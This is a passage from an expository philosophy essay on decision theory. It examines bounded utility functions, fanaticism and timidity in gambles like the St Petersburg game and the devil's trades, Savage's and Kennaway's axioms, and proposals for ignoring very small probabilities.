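She prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers E to D because E is larger and closer to nature. But she prefers C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Transitivity requires her to change at least one of these preferences but doesn't specify which. Her desires for space, a short commute and nature may not determine which one to change either.

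Some economists try to identify the consistent preferences a person would have if she made no mistakes, and use them to measure her welfare. Thoma argues that these preferences may not exist until the person has made up her mind. The same could be true of someone with vague preferences about a trillion happy lives. The axioms require her to settle on a definite utility, but nobody else can work out what it should be if her present attitudes don't determine it.

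On the realist view, utilities can be right or wrong, so anyone with better evidence may correct them. If utility measures welfare, a doctor might know better than a patient how bad life with a particular illness would be. But nobody may change a utility just because it leads to an inconvenient result. Someone who adds up the welfare of a trillion people can check the figures for mistakes, but she cannot cap the total at a billion. Thoma allows that economists might have objective grounds for filling in a person's preferences. They would then be measuring something other than what that person wants, and would partly give up the aim of deferring to her judgement.

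A modeller can therefore adopt an upper limit on utility if she finds, on reflection, that no prize would tempt her if the chance of winning it were small enough. A realist needs evidence that value itself has a limit, or an argument that the utility used to make choices should level off even though value does not.

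## Putting an upper limit on utility

The simplest repair is to use a utility function that levels off. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls this the orthodox reply to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny enough chance of something good enough. As Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a survey essay from 2025, points out, the standard axiom systems for expected utility typically require utility to be bounded anyway. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms do not, but they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes.)

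Suppose a person cares about the number of good lives and gives n of them the utility

u(n) = n/(n + K), where K is one million.

| Good lives | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.999 |
| 1 trillion | 0.999999 |

Utility rises with each additional life saved but never reaches 1, and it equals 1/2 when K lives are saved. For numbers far below K, utility is almost proportional to lives saved, so she ranks gambles involving a few thousand lives almost exactly by the average number saved.

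An expected utility is now a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it must lie between 0 and 1 too, even if the gamble has infinitely many outcomes. In a St Petersburg game that pays 2ᵏ good lives, the result for toss k adds

1/2ᵏ × 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ + K) = 1/(2ᵏ + K).

The early terms are each about one millionth, and well after the twentieth toss each is roughly half the one before. The total is about 0.0000194, so the game is as good as 19 or 20 lives for certain. Menger's trick of making the prizes grow faster cannot make the total infinite, because no prize can add more to it than its own probability.

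Gambles with bad outcomes need a lower limit as well. If n lives of suffering have utility −n/(n + K), the total gains and the total losses of any gamble are each at most 1, so the Pasadena game has the same value in whatever order we add its terms. We can give heaven utility 1 and hell −1. A 90% chance of heaven and a 10% chance of hell then has expected utility 0.8, and the reverse has −0.8. The calculation with infinities gave no answer in either case. Christiano's contradictions disappear too, because his list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, has to end. A utility of 0.001, for example, can double only nine times without passing the limit.

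### What the limit costs

Someone assured of a billion good lives has a utility of just over 0.999. Suppose she can exchange them for a gamble with a 99.8% chance of a larger number and a 0.2% chance of none. Even if the prize had the maximum utility of 1, the gamble's expected utility would be only 0.998, so she refuses it however many lives she could win. In general, she will not accept a gamble between a prize and nothing unless the chance of winning is greater than the utility of what she already has.

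Many people would call that prudent when a billion lives are at stake. The lower limit leads to a choice that is much harder to defend. Suppose a billion people are certain to suffer, which has a utility of about −0.999, unless she takes a gamble with a 0.2% chance of sparing everyone and a 99.8% chance of increasing the number who suffer to a trillion, or to 10¹⁰⁰. Because utility cannot fall below −1, the gamble's expected utility is at least −0.998, so she takes it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of lower limits, since extra years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

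### The devil's trades

The alternatives to an upper limit also have troubling consequences. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a person who would otherwise die tonight has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and cuts the chance of winning by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its owner will almost certainly die tonight, because the chance that it works is about 2 in 10²².

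She can respond in three ways. She can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). She can refuse some trade however much the devil increases the prize, which they call timidity. Or she can give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

The choice does not depend on these particular numbers or on expected utility theory. Suppose a large enough increase in the prize can always outweigh a slight fall in the chance of winning it. Starting from any sure good, we can reduce the chance in small steps to any level above zero, increasing the prize each time so that every step is an improvement. By transitivity, the final long shot is better than the sure good, a conclusion known as fanaticism.

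Someone who maximises expected utility is timid if their utility has an upper limit and fanatical if it doesn't. The table shows the function above applied to the devil's tickets, counting happy years instead of lives.

| Trades made | Years | Chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 0.9920 | 0.98221 |
| 9 | 10⁹ | 0.9910 | 0.99005 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.9900 | 0.98995 |
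| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² |

She makes nine trades and stops with a 99.1% chance of a billion years. She would refuse the tenth even if the devil offered 10¹⁰⁰ years. Stopping after nine seems far better than making no trades or all of them. But her only new objection to the tenth trade is that a billion years is already close to the most she can value.

### Accepting every trade, or ranking in a circle

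The fanatic's obvious problem is that she dies. Beckstead and Thomas rely on more than this, because nobody can really imagine such prizes and intuitions about them may be unreliable. They show that fanaticism leads to a version of the St Petersburg game even without assuming expected utility theory. Given any first prize, a fanatic must think some second prize is so good that a 1/2 chance of it beats the first for certain, some third prize is so good that a 1/4 chance of it beats the second for certain, and so on with chances of 1/8, 1/16 and smaller. A gamble that offers all the later prizes at those chances is then better than every prize it can pay. The same trouble arose with Lin's ticket, which she preferred to any result it could have.

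Fanatics also have to put infinite goods first. If a tiny chance of some huge finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a magnificent finite utopia, but as fanatics they would probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, and would continue even as each failure made success less likely. Even when fanatics act normally, their reasons are strange. They might avoid smoking mainly to live long enough for someone to discover how to provide infinite value, and only slightly to avoid lung cancer.

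Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity and refer readers to Larry Temkin's work on it. The familiar difficulty is that someone with circular preferences can end up paying money for nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they accept that the problems with the other two options are a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

### Refusing a trade

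One defense of timidity is that even a small cut in the chance of an enormous prize is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. If the ticket wins, an improved raffle usually saves 10,000, but one time in a hundred the machinery fails and it saves 999. The next version usually saves 100,000, or 998 if the machinery fails. Each version multiplies the usual prize by ten but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one person fewer than the version before. Every step looks like an improvement, but the thousandth version saves nobody when the machinery fails, so compared with the original raffle it offers a slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger prize. If a theory implies that this last raffle is no better than the first, it must also imply that at least one of the steps is not an improvement.

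Someone with K at one million rejects the twelfth step. Raising the usual prize from 10¹⁴ lives to 10¹⁵ adds only 0.9 billionths to her expected utility, while the small chance of saving one person fewer subtracts 1.0 billionths. So an upper limit on utility causes problems even when nobody is giving up a sure thing.

A theory that puts an upper limit on utility can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was as happy as the present, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a miserable history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, total value is already so near the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing to it. The second policy can therefore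 rank higher, even though it will almost certainly do nothing.

### Lives that the choice cannot affect

The conspiracy case works because lives in the past bring total utility closer to its limit, so further lives add less. Any lives that the chooser cannot affect can change her choice in the same way. Suppose she can either create a million good lives for certain or take a 50% chance of creating ten million. If there are no other lives, the sure option has utility 0.5 and the gamble about 0.45, so she takes the sure option. If a distant galaxy already contains a billion good lives, both options add very little utility, but the gamble adds about five times as much, so she takes the gamble.

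Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, raises the same objection about past lives. Someone deciding how to help people today might need to know, for example, how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Kosonen (2025), in *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism*, finds this absurd, because nobody should have to observe distant parts of the universe to work out what is right.

The dependence gets worse when the distant population is uncertain. In an example modeled on Beckstead and Thomas, another galaxy has a 50% chance of containing 10¹⁹ good lives and is otherwise empty. The first option has a 5 × 10⁻¹³ chance of creating 10¹⁹ good lives here, and can succeed only if the other galaxy is empty. The second has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many lives, but can succeed only if the other galaxy is populated. With K at one million, the first option adds 5 ×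 10⁻¹³ to her expected utility and the second only 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so she prefers the first even though it would create fewer lives and is less likely to succeed.

Barrett gives a starker version. The chooser is almost certainly in a world with 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that she is the only person who exists. She can choose to add 10⁶⁰ lives if the world has 10¹⁰ people, or one life if she is alone. If the utility of 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the limit, she should choose the single life, a verdict Barrett calls worse than fanatical. With K at one million, 10¹⁰ lives are not close enough, and the problem starts only when the larger world has more than about 10³⁰ people. But every utility function with an upper limit has this problem once the larger world's population is big enough, because the utility that more lives can add eventually shrinks below any fixed amount.

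One response is for an agent to apply her bounded utility function only to the lives her own choice adds, ignoring distant lives. But this creates a problem for groups. If a thousand such agents each chose between a guaranteed million lives and a 50% chance of ten million, each would take the guaranteed million. Together they would create a billion lives, when independent gambles would almost certainly have created more than four billion.

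The strength of the objection depends on what utility represents. If it represents one person's preferences, she may care how her contribution compares with what already exists, as someone might care more about founding a city's first library than its fiftieth. But if it represents how much a life is worth, it is hard to accept that this depends on people in the distant galaxy, because they don't make new lives here less good for those who live them.

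### Where to put the limit

The upper limit of 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by a thousand would raise it to 1,000 without changing any decision. The value of K does matter, because it determines how many lives it takes to get near the limit. For three values of K, the table gives a threshold for a gamble's chance of winning. If the chance is at or below that threshold, no prize is large enough to persuade someone to give up what she has.

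| K | Assured of one life | Assured of a billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²¹ |

A low K makes people with a lot to lose extremely cautious, but a high K again favors the long shots that the limit should exclude. Kosonen gives the example of choosing between a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people and one that saves one person for certain. Someone whose K is one million chooses the certain rescue, but for someone whose K is 10³⁰, the long shot is about ten times as good. The second person's utility is bounded and she is not a fanatic by the strict definition, but Kosonen warns that a very high limit can still give verdicts that look fanatical.

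A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a recent defence of bounded utility on the forum LessWrong, turned this into a dilemma. If the limit is low enough to matter in practice, it resembles scope insensitivity, the common failure to care more as the number of victims grows. If it is too high ever to be reached, nobody could tell it from having no limit. The author replied that the limit is above the best future one could hope for humanity, but not wildly above it, and that the post was not about practical decisions. This is a fair answer to the second half of the dilemma, because a limit that never affects real choices can still keep a person's preferences consistent in imaginary ones, where the contradictions arise.

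The shape of the function matters as much as the limit. In another of Barrett's cases, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Barrett says that someone near enough to the limit would prefer the sure thousand, because the research could add almost nothing more. But the thousand lives also add less near the limit. With the function n/(n + K), where n is the number of lives and K is one million, the research is at least 900 times as good, however many other lives there are. Tarsney's rescuer, whose utility is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, does choose the sure thousand. Her function has the advantage that a known number of distant lives never affects her choices, because each of them halves what every option adds. Someone choosing between these functions has to accept either a preference for the sure thousand or choices that can depend on distant lives.

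### Reading the limit off preferences

On the modelling view, we measure K from a person's preferences, just as we measure the traveller's utility for Bangkok, so the limit is not arbitrary. We can ask her how many good lives for certain would be exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best possible future and a 50% chance of nothing. If she says a million, K is a million. Someone else may say a billion without either of them being mistaken. The answers will be rough, since few people could tell from their own preferences whether their K is 10⁹ or 10¹⁰.

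*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues for bounded utility mainly from introspection. It reports that trying to imagine better and better utopias feels like approaching an optimum, whereas someone who valued only paper clips could always improve a world by adding more. It allows that other people's values may differ. It gives less weight to a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that someone with unbounded utilities can accept an infinite series of bets, each favourable, and be sure to lose overall.

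The feeling that value levels off as outcomes improve is only weak evidence that a person's utility is bounded. People find it hard to picture the difference between a trillion lives and a quadrillion, so someone whose concern had no limit would have the same feeling. Choices are a better test. If a person would rather save one stranger than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of any future, however good, her utility is bounded, whatever she feels when she pictures utopia.

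The commenter who posed the dilemma also feared "utility death", in which people near the maximum care less and less about each new thing until they care about nothing. With K at one million, an extra life adds only a millionth as much when there are already a billion others. On the modelling view this is harmless, because choices depend on how gains compare with each other, and dividing all of them by a million leaves every choice the same. The worry is more serious for a realist who thinks that utility measures strength of desire, because smaller gains in utility would then mean that people really did care less.

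### Defending the limit as a claim about value

A realist cannot determine K by asking people what they prefer. She might hold that value itself levels off. Beckstead and Thomas mention Bernard Williams's classic argument that this is true of the years in a single life, though they doubt it. The view is much less plausible for the number of lives. Barrett objects that if happy lives are valuable, it would be morally arbitrary to count a later one as worth less than the first.

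Alternatively, she might hold that value has no limit but that the utility used for making choices should level off. The billionth life is then as good as the first, and the limit reflects caution about risking value. She avoids saying that some lives matter less, but she needs a separate argument for such extreme caution. Ordinary caution does not require a limit. Someone whose utility grew with the logarithm of the number of lives would be cautious about every gamble, but would still accept any of the devil's trades if he raised the prize enough.

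Doubt about whether value has an upper limit causes a further problem. Suppose a realist is 99% sure that value levels off and gives a 1% chance to a theory on which it does not. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to theories instead of people. If her ranking of gambles and each theory's ranking follow expected utility, and she accepts any ranking that all the theories share, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. A sum with one unbounded term is normally unbounded, so she would be fanatical however small her doubt.

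She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most probable, as Gustafsson and Torpman have proposed. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result may be a reason not to use expected utility for moral uncertainty at all, rather than a reason to become a fanatic. Someone who takes the modelling view can take her refusal of long shots to establish that her utility is bounded. But if she ranks gambles by expected utility, she must either give the unbounded theory no weight, even to break ties, or sometimes choose against the ranking given by every theory she takes seriously.

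## Leaving out some gambles or very small probabilities

Someone who rejects an upper limit on utility can instead limit what the expected utility calculation covers. She can decline to rank some gambles, or ignore possibilities whose probabilities are very small.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so a person can satisfy its axioms and have unbounded utility. The LessWrong post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* calls it a myth that her utility function must also describe her preferences between infinite gambles, and constructs a counterexample.

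In a simplified version, a person can receive a dollar, which has utility 1, or one of infinitely many postcards, each with utility 0. Gamble L gives the first postcard with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. She values L at 2 units, and she values any mixture of L with a finite gamble by taking the probability-weighted average of their values. For example, an even chance of L or a postcard is worth 1 unit to her, the same as the dollar. Her preferences among these gambles satisfy all four axioms. But the expected utility of L is 0, and she prefers L to the dollar even though every possible result of L is worse than the dollar.

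To rule out such preferences, we need another axiom that ties the value of an infinite gamble to the values of its outcomes. Dominance is the natural choice, but together with the other axioms it requires utility to be bounded. By dominance, a St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility is better than any finite number of units. Continuity requires some mixture of the game and nothing to be exactly as good as 1 unit. But even a one-in-a-million chance of the game is better than 1 unit, because the same chance of a version capped at 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ units is worth about 2 units. The same argument works for any chance above zero, so no mixture is exactly as good as 1 unit. The axioms can therefore apply to all infinite gambles only if utility has an upper limit. A similar game with losses shows that it needs a lower limit too.

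### Why Savage's axioms imply a limit

Savage's first six postulates give a person probabilities and a utility function that works for acts with finitely many outcomes. His seventh, P7, is the axiom that connects infinite gambles to their outcomes, and it extends the utility function to the remaining acts. Since a dollar is better than every possible result of L, preferring L to a dollar would violate P7.

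P7 forces utility to be bounded because Savage requires an agent to rank so many acts. An act can assign any outcome to any state of the world, and his postulates let us divide the states as finely as we like, so we can find events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility were unbounded, we could attach prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on units to these events, and the agent would have to rank the resulting St Petersburg game. She would then face the conflict between P7 and the sure-thing principle that arose with games A and B.

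Savage did not know about this consequence when he wrote the axioms. Peter Fishburn proved it later, and Savage included the result in the second edition of his book. The limit also rules out games that cause no trouble. Suppose a player wins k units of utility if heads first comes up on toss k. Her expected utility is finite: 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. But the prizes have no upper limit, so Savage's axioms do not allow a person to value them in this way.

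### Kennaway's axioms

Richard Kennaway, in *Utility need not be bounded*, argues that the fault lies in Savage's axioms. He compares the problem to measuring the area under a curve. Some curves have a finite area and others an infinite one. For a wave that rises and falls forever, the running total never settles, so the area is undefined. Mathematicians deal with this by defining area for simple curves, extending the definition through limits, and accepting that some curves have no area, rather than by concluding that numbers must have an upper limit.

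He treats gambles the same way in his axioms, starting with acts that have finitely many different outcomes and adding acts with infinitely many only as limits of these.

| Prize if heads first comes on toss k | Treatment under Kennaway's axioms |
|---|---|
| k units | Finite utility (2 units) |
| 2ᵏ units | Infinite utility |
| 2ᵏ units, but every second prize is a loss | No utility, and no place in the ranking |

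The Pasadena game is also left unranked. Kennaway says that all preferences satisfying Savage's axioms also satisfy his own, with the same probabilities and utilities. Some details of the proofs were missing when he first described the system, but he later reported that he had filled them in.

Kennaway calls gambles with infinite utility "second-class citizens" because the theory does not distinguish between them. Adding one unit to every prize in a St Petersburg game does not make it better, which violates both dominance and the sure-thing principle. He accepts this because he considers intuitions about infinite games unreliable. The case of Lin, who keeps paying to swap a known prize for a fresh ticket, illustrates the drawback. Under his axioms she would still make every trade, but by her own ranking she would have lost nothing.

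One commenter compared excluding awkward games to claiming to have escaped Arrow's theorem by excluding awkward elections. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Kennaway replied that he excludes less than Savage does. He does allow more utility functions, but Savage's axioms let a person rank every gamble. Someone with bounded utility can put a value on a Pasadena game with dollar prizes, but under Kennaway's axioms someone whose utility is proportional to money cannot, even if she thinks there is some chance that she will face such a game. Kennaway answers that the question lies outside the theory, and that one can ask "but what if?" about anything a theory leaves out.

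Jeffrey's theory excludes the paradoxical games in another way. Its only gambles are those that the world already contains, so we cannot create new ones by attaching prizes to events however we like. Kennaway reads the theory as allowing unbounded utility as long as every gamble has a finite value, and on this reading it permits the game that pays k units. Goodsell describes Jeffrey as stricter. Jeffrey did argue that nobody could offer a St Petersburg game because nobody could cover all the prizes, and Kennaway points out that this applies equally to the game that pays k units.

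### Finite lists of possibilities

A stricter proposal is that a person's beliefs should include only finitely many possibilities, which keeps her expected utilities finite. But as Christiano objected, she can always think of more possibilities.

Suppose an agent lists the possible consequences of an act one at a time, and each has half the probability of the last and twice the stakes. If they are all good, each adds the same amount to the act's value, so the total keeps rising as she lists more. If good and bad consequences alternate, the total switches between 1 and 0, and her choice may depend on when she stops.

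The consequences missing from an agent's finite list may be far more important than any on it. A defender of finite lists can compare them to the rounded distances that computers use, but rounding does little harm because a house 30.001 metres away is much like one 30 metres away. A finite list also limits learning, because a possibility that is not on it has probability zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

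She could instead represent her beliefs by an endless sequence of longer and longer lists. Christiano asked what would determine the sequence. Two people could agree about every probability and still list the possibilities in different orders, which brings back the difficulty with the Pasadena game.

### Probabilities that fall fast enough

She can also keep infinitely many possibilities and require their probabilities to fall fast enough for the expected gains and expected losses to be finite. Suppose the prizes are 2, 4, 8, … units and each prize is r times as probable as the one before. The gamble's expected value is 2(1 − r)/(1 − 2r) if r is less than 1/2, and infinite otherwise.

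| r | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 51 |
| 0.499 | 501 |
| 0.5 | Infinite |

A finite total stays finite when she learns something new. If she had given the evidence a probability of 1/10, updating on it makes any possibility at most ten times as likely, so the total gains and losses can grow at most tenfold. But a finite total is not always useful, because few people could tell whether their own r was 0.49 or 0.499, and the gamble is worth about ten times as much at 0.499.

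Restricting her probabilities is also not enough by itself. However quickly they fall, prizes that grow fast enough can still make the total infinite, as Menger's did. She therefore has to claim that none of her actual options has such prizes. That is a claim about how the stakes in the world are related to their probabilities. (Some replies to Pascal's mugging make such a claim by giving larger promises lower probabilities.)

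### Ignoring very small probabilities

A person can avoid restricting her beliefs by ignoring the smallest probabilities when she makes decisions. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this for his own game, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In the simplest version, she deletes every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and maximises expected utility.

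Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rationality does not require us to consider outcomes with arbitrarily low probabilities. He developed the idea for the Pasadena game. If we ignore outcomes less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 remain, and their probability-weighted payoffs add up to about 0.72 in any order.

Smith treats discounting as permissible, whereas Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) treats it as required. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in a St Petersburg game or a case like Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death when they could have avoided it. According to Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Smith lets the threshold vary between situations and suggests that it may not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes.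 In that form, Smith's proposal would not help with a single enormous promise like the mugger's.

The table shows what three proposed thresholds imply for the St Petersburg game.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | About 13 units |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About 17 units |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | About 50 units |

Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, set the threshold for negligible probabilities at the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet used the difference between the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37. Monton sets his threshold at roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row, and he thinks that each person may choose their own threshold within reason.

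No threshold excludes all the long shots that seem objectionable. If Monton's threshold is just under 1 in 2 quadrillion and utility is unbounded, any sure good is still worse than a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a good enough prize. A slightly smaller chance, below the threshold, is worth nothing, even though taking it hardly seems less reasonable. Kosonen notes that a vague threshold might make this less troubling.

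Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores possibilities below a probability threshold will be indifferent between a risk below that threshold and a much smaller one, and between such a risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse. If her threshold is one in a million, she would not pay a penny to reduce the chance of a disaster from one in two million to one in two trillion.

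### Sotala's argument from repetition

A threshold is less arbitrary if it follows from the reason for using averages. Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, argues that a 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because someone who takes many such chances will gain an average of about ten cents from each. On this view, using expected utility assumes that gambles are repeated often enough for the average to be a good guide.

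Sotala imagines an offer of a 10⁻²¹ chance of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. A person who accepted one such offer every second for sixty years would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that none of them succeeded would be 0.999999999998. He therefore suggests ignoring a probability if we would expect fewer than one success in a lifetime of similar deals. By this rule, someone with 200 opportunities to take a one-in-a-hundred chance should count that probability, because they would expect two successes, while someone with 333 opportunities to take a one-in-100-trillion chance should ignore it, whatever the prize.

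The argument that maximising expected utility almost certainly works best in the long run holds for some repeated gambles but not all. Kosonen describes a devil who offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years. Heads would create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails would bring fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Accepting has the higher expected utility, but heads is so unlikely ever to come up that refusing every offer will almost certainly turn out better. The long-run argument therefore recommends refusing.

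But expected utility theory also rests on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. These are conditions on preferences between single gambles, and anyone who satisfies them maximises expected utility even in a choice she will face only once. So although Sotala's argument removes one reason for counting tiny probabilities, a person who ignores them must still reject an axiom.

Considering choices as a series can also favour maximising. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when we consider the larger series a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us always to choose the option with the highest expected moral value. This argument is most convincing when the series is long enough to contain many successes. Sotala's 1.9 billion trades would produce about two trillionths of a success on average. If all eight billion people alive made the same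 trades, the average would be about 0.015, and with enough future generations it would exceed 1. Whether the argument favours making the trades therefore depends on whose choices belong to the series, a question Sotala raises but leaves open.

He also accepts that a threshold of one expected success is too high, because it would mean not wearing a seat belt, and he does not know how to choose a better one. A commenter pointed out that the rule changes abruptly at the threshold. If someone lives eighty years, a catastrophe that happens every 79.99 years could dominate her decisions, but she would ignore one that happens every 80.01 years.

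The commenter also gives a case about how we group risks. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. If a person considers the diseases separately, she ignores each one and the diet seems harmless. But if the risks are independent, her chance of catching at least one is about 63%.

### A lottery in which every prize is unlikely

A person can ignore good outcomes in the same way. Suppose she treats any probability below one in a million as zero, and she is about to receive a random ticket in a lottery with two million tickets. Ticket 1 pays $1,000,000.01, ticket 2 pays $1,000,000.02, and so on, so every ticket wins a different prize. Each prize has a probability of one in two million, so the ticket is worth nothing to her, although she is certain to receive more than a million dollars.

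She might lower her threshold whenever it would exclude every outcome. Kosonen observes that this cannot help if every outcome has probability zero, as when an ideally sharp dart hits a board on which every point has a different value. It also fails in a more ordinary case, where a coin toss decides whether she gets a lottery ticket or nothing. The threshold excludes every prize but not "nothing", which has a 50% chance, so she has no reason to lower it. She then ignores the prizes, scales the probability of nothing up to 1, and treats a 50% chance of more than a million dollars as if she were certain to get nothing.

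A better reply is to group outcomes before applying the threshold. According to Kosonen, the most natural way to do this is to treat outcomes as the same if the person is indifferent between them. This works if the two million tickets all win the same car in slightly different shades and she does not care which she gets, but it fails for the cash lottery, because she prefers each prize to the one a cent below it.

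Wider groups would solve that problem. The million smallest prizes, up to $1,010,000, could form one group with a probability of 1/2. But the width of the groups would then need a justification. In another lottery, a group of all prizes over a million dollars might contain many ordinary prizes and one of 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. The group as a whole would pass the threshold, and the enormous prize would dominate its average.

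### Dominance and the extreme tails

Ignoring outcomes also conflicts with dominance. A ticket with a one-in-two-million chance of a million dollars is better than no ticket, since it can only help, but a threshold of one in a million makes them equal. A person can fix this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties, but that does not help if she must choose between a sure $1,000,000 and the cash lottery. Every ticket in the lottery pays more than $1,000,000, yet she counts the lottery as worth nothing and takes the sure sum.

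Some defenders apply the threshold to states of the world instead of outcomes. Kosonen examines three versions of this idea and finds that each violates some form of dominance and that two also allow circular preferences.

Kosonen's more promising alternative, tail discounting, orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes. In the cash lottery, a person who cuts off one millionth of the probability at each end ignores two tickets from the bottom and two from the top. The average of the rest is still about $1,010,000. The method does not depend on how finely we divide the outcomes, because many small probabilities in the middle still count. Kosonen finds that it also avoids these violations of dominance.

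Ignoring small probabilities may not avoid fanaticism, though. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring them, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

### Paying to prevent a trade

Tail discounting still violates independence, so anyone who uses it can be exploited. Kosonen illustrates the problem with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays a huge prize for guessing all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five of them.

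Suppose the chance of guessing at least five is 1 in 1,000, with a prize of $100, and the chance of guessing all seven is 1 in 10 million, with a prize of $10 billion. The person values money in proportion to the amount, and her threshold is again one in a million. Ticket A is therefore worthless to her, while ticket B is worth about ten cents.

She owns ticket B. If she guesses at least five numbers correctly, someone will offer her ticket A in exchange before she learns whether she got the other two. Her chance of having all seven right will then be 1 in 10,000, well above the threshold. Ticket A will be worth about a million dollars to her at that point, so she will trade.

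She can foresee this. Ticket B pays only if she guesses five numbers, and in that case she will swap it for ticket A, so waiting for the offer amounts to owning ticket A from the start. She thinks ticket A is worthless, so she pays five cents to prevent the offer. She keeps ticket B but loses five cents, which she could have saved by turning the offer down.

Lin, who maximised expected utility without a limit, also paid to avoid a trade that she knew she would accept, but exploiting her required a game with infinitely many prizes. Two ordinary lottery tickets are enough to exploit someone who ignores small probabilities, so it is harder for that person to dismiss the objection as a curiosity about infinity.

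She could resolve in advance to refuse the offer, but she would then have to turn down what she considers a million dollars for the sake of $100. Smith and Monton answer a related objection by saying that people should evaluate similar choices together. Kosonen argues that this answer does not apply here, because the person faces a single lottery and the trouble comes from one choice following another.

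Replacing the threshold with knowledge leads to the same difficulty. On this view, a person should rule out whatever she knows to be false and then maximise expected utility. She may know that a mugger will not deliver a quadrillion happy days. But if she can also know that she will not guess all seven numbers correctly, ticket A is worthless to her now. If she then guessed five correctly, she would no longer know this and would trade, so she too would pay to prevent the offer.

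### Small chances shared between people

When many people each ignore a small chance, the results can be disastrous. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth unless at least one of many defence systems stops it. Suppose there are ten million systems, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of success and a small cost of firing. If every operator ignores probabilities below one in a million, none of them fires, because each sees only the cost. If they had all fired, the probability of stopping the asteroid would have been about 99.3%.

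The same thing can happen when one act exposes many people to a small risk. In another of her cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is below the threshold. By their own standards, each of them should therefore welcome the shot, although it will very probably injure somebody.

The operators could instead ask whether the whole group has a good chance of success. They would then fire, but whether each of them should fire would depend on how many other stations there were. An operator with the only station on Earth would have the same one-in-two-million chance and, by this test, should do nothing. If she maximized expected utility based on lives saved, she would fire in both cases. With eight billion people at risk, firing the only station saves 4,000 lives on average, and if all the other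 stations fire too, hers saves about 27 more.

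## Comparing gambles without ordinary expected values

A person can keep unbounded or infinite utilities, and take every probability into account, if she changes how she compares gambles. She can use a number system with many infinite values, compare two gambles without calculating an expected utility for either, or rely on stochastic dominance alone.

### Hyperreal numbers

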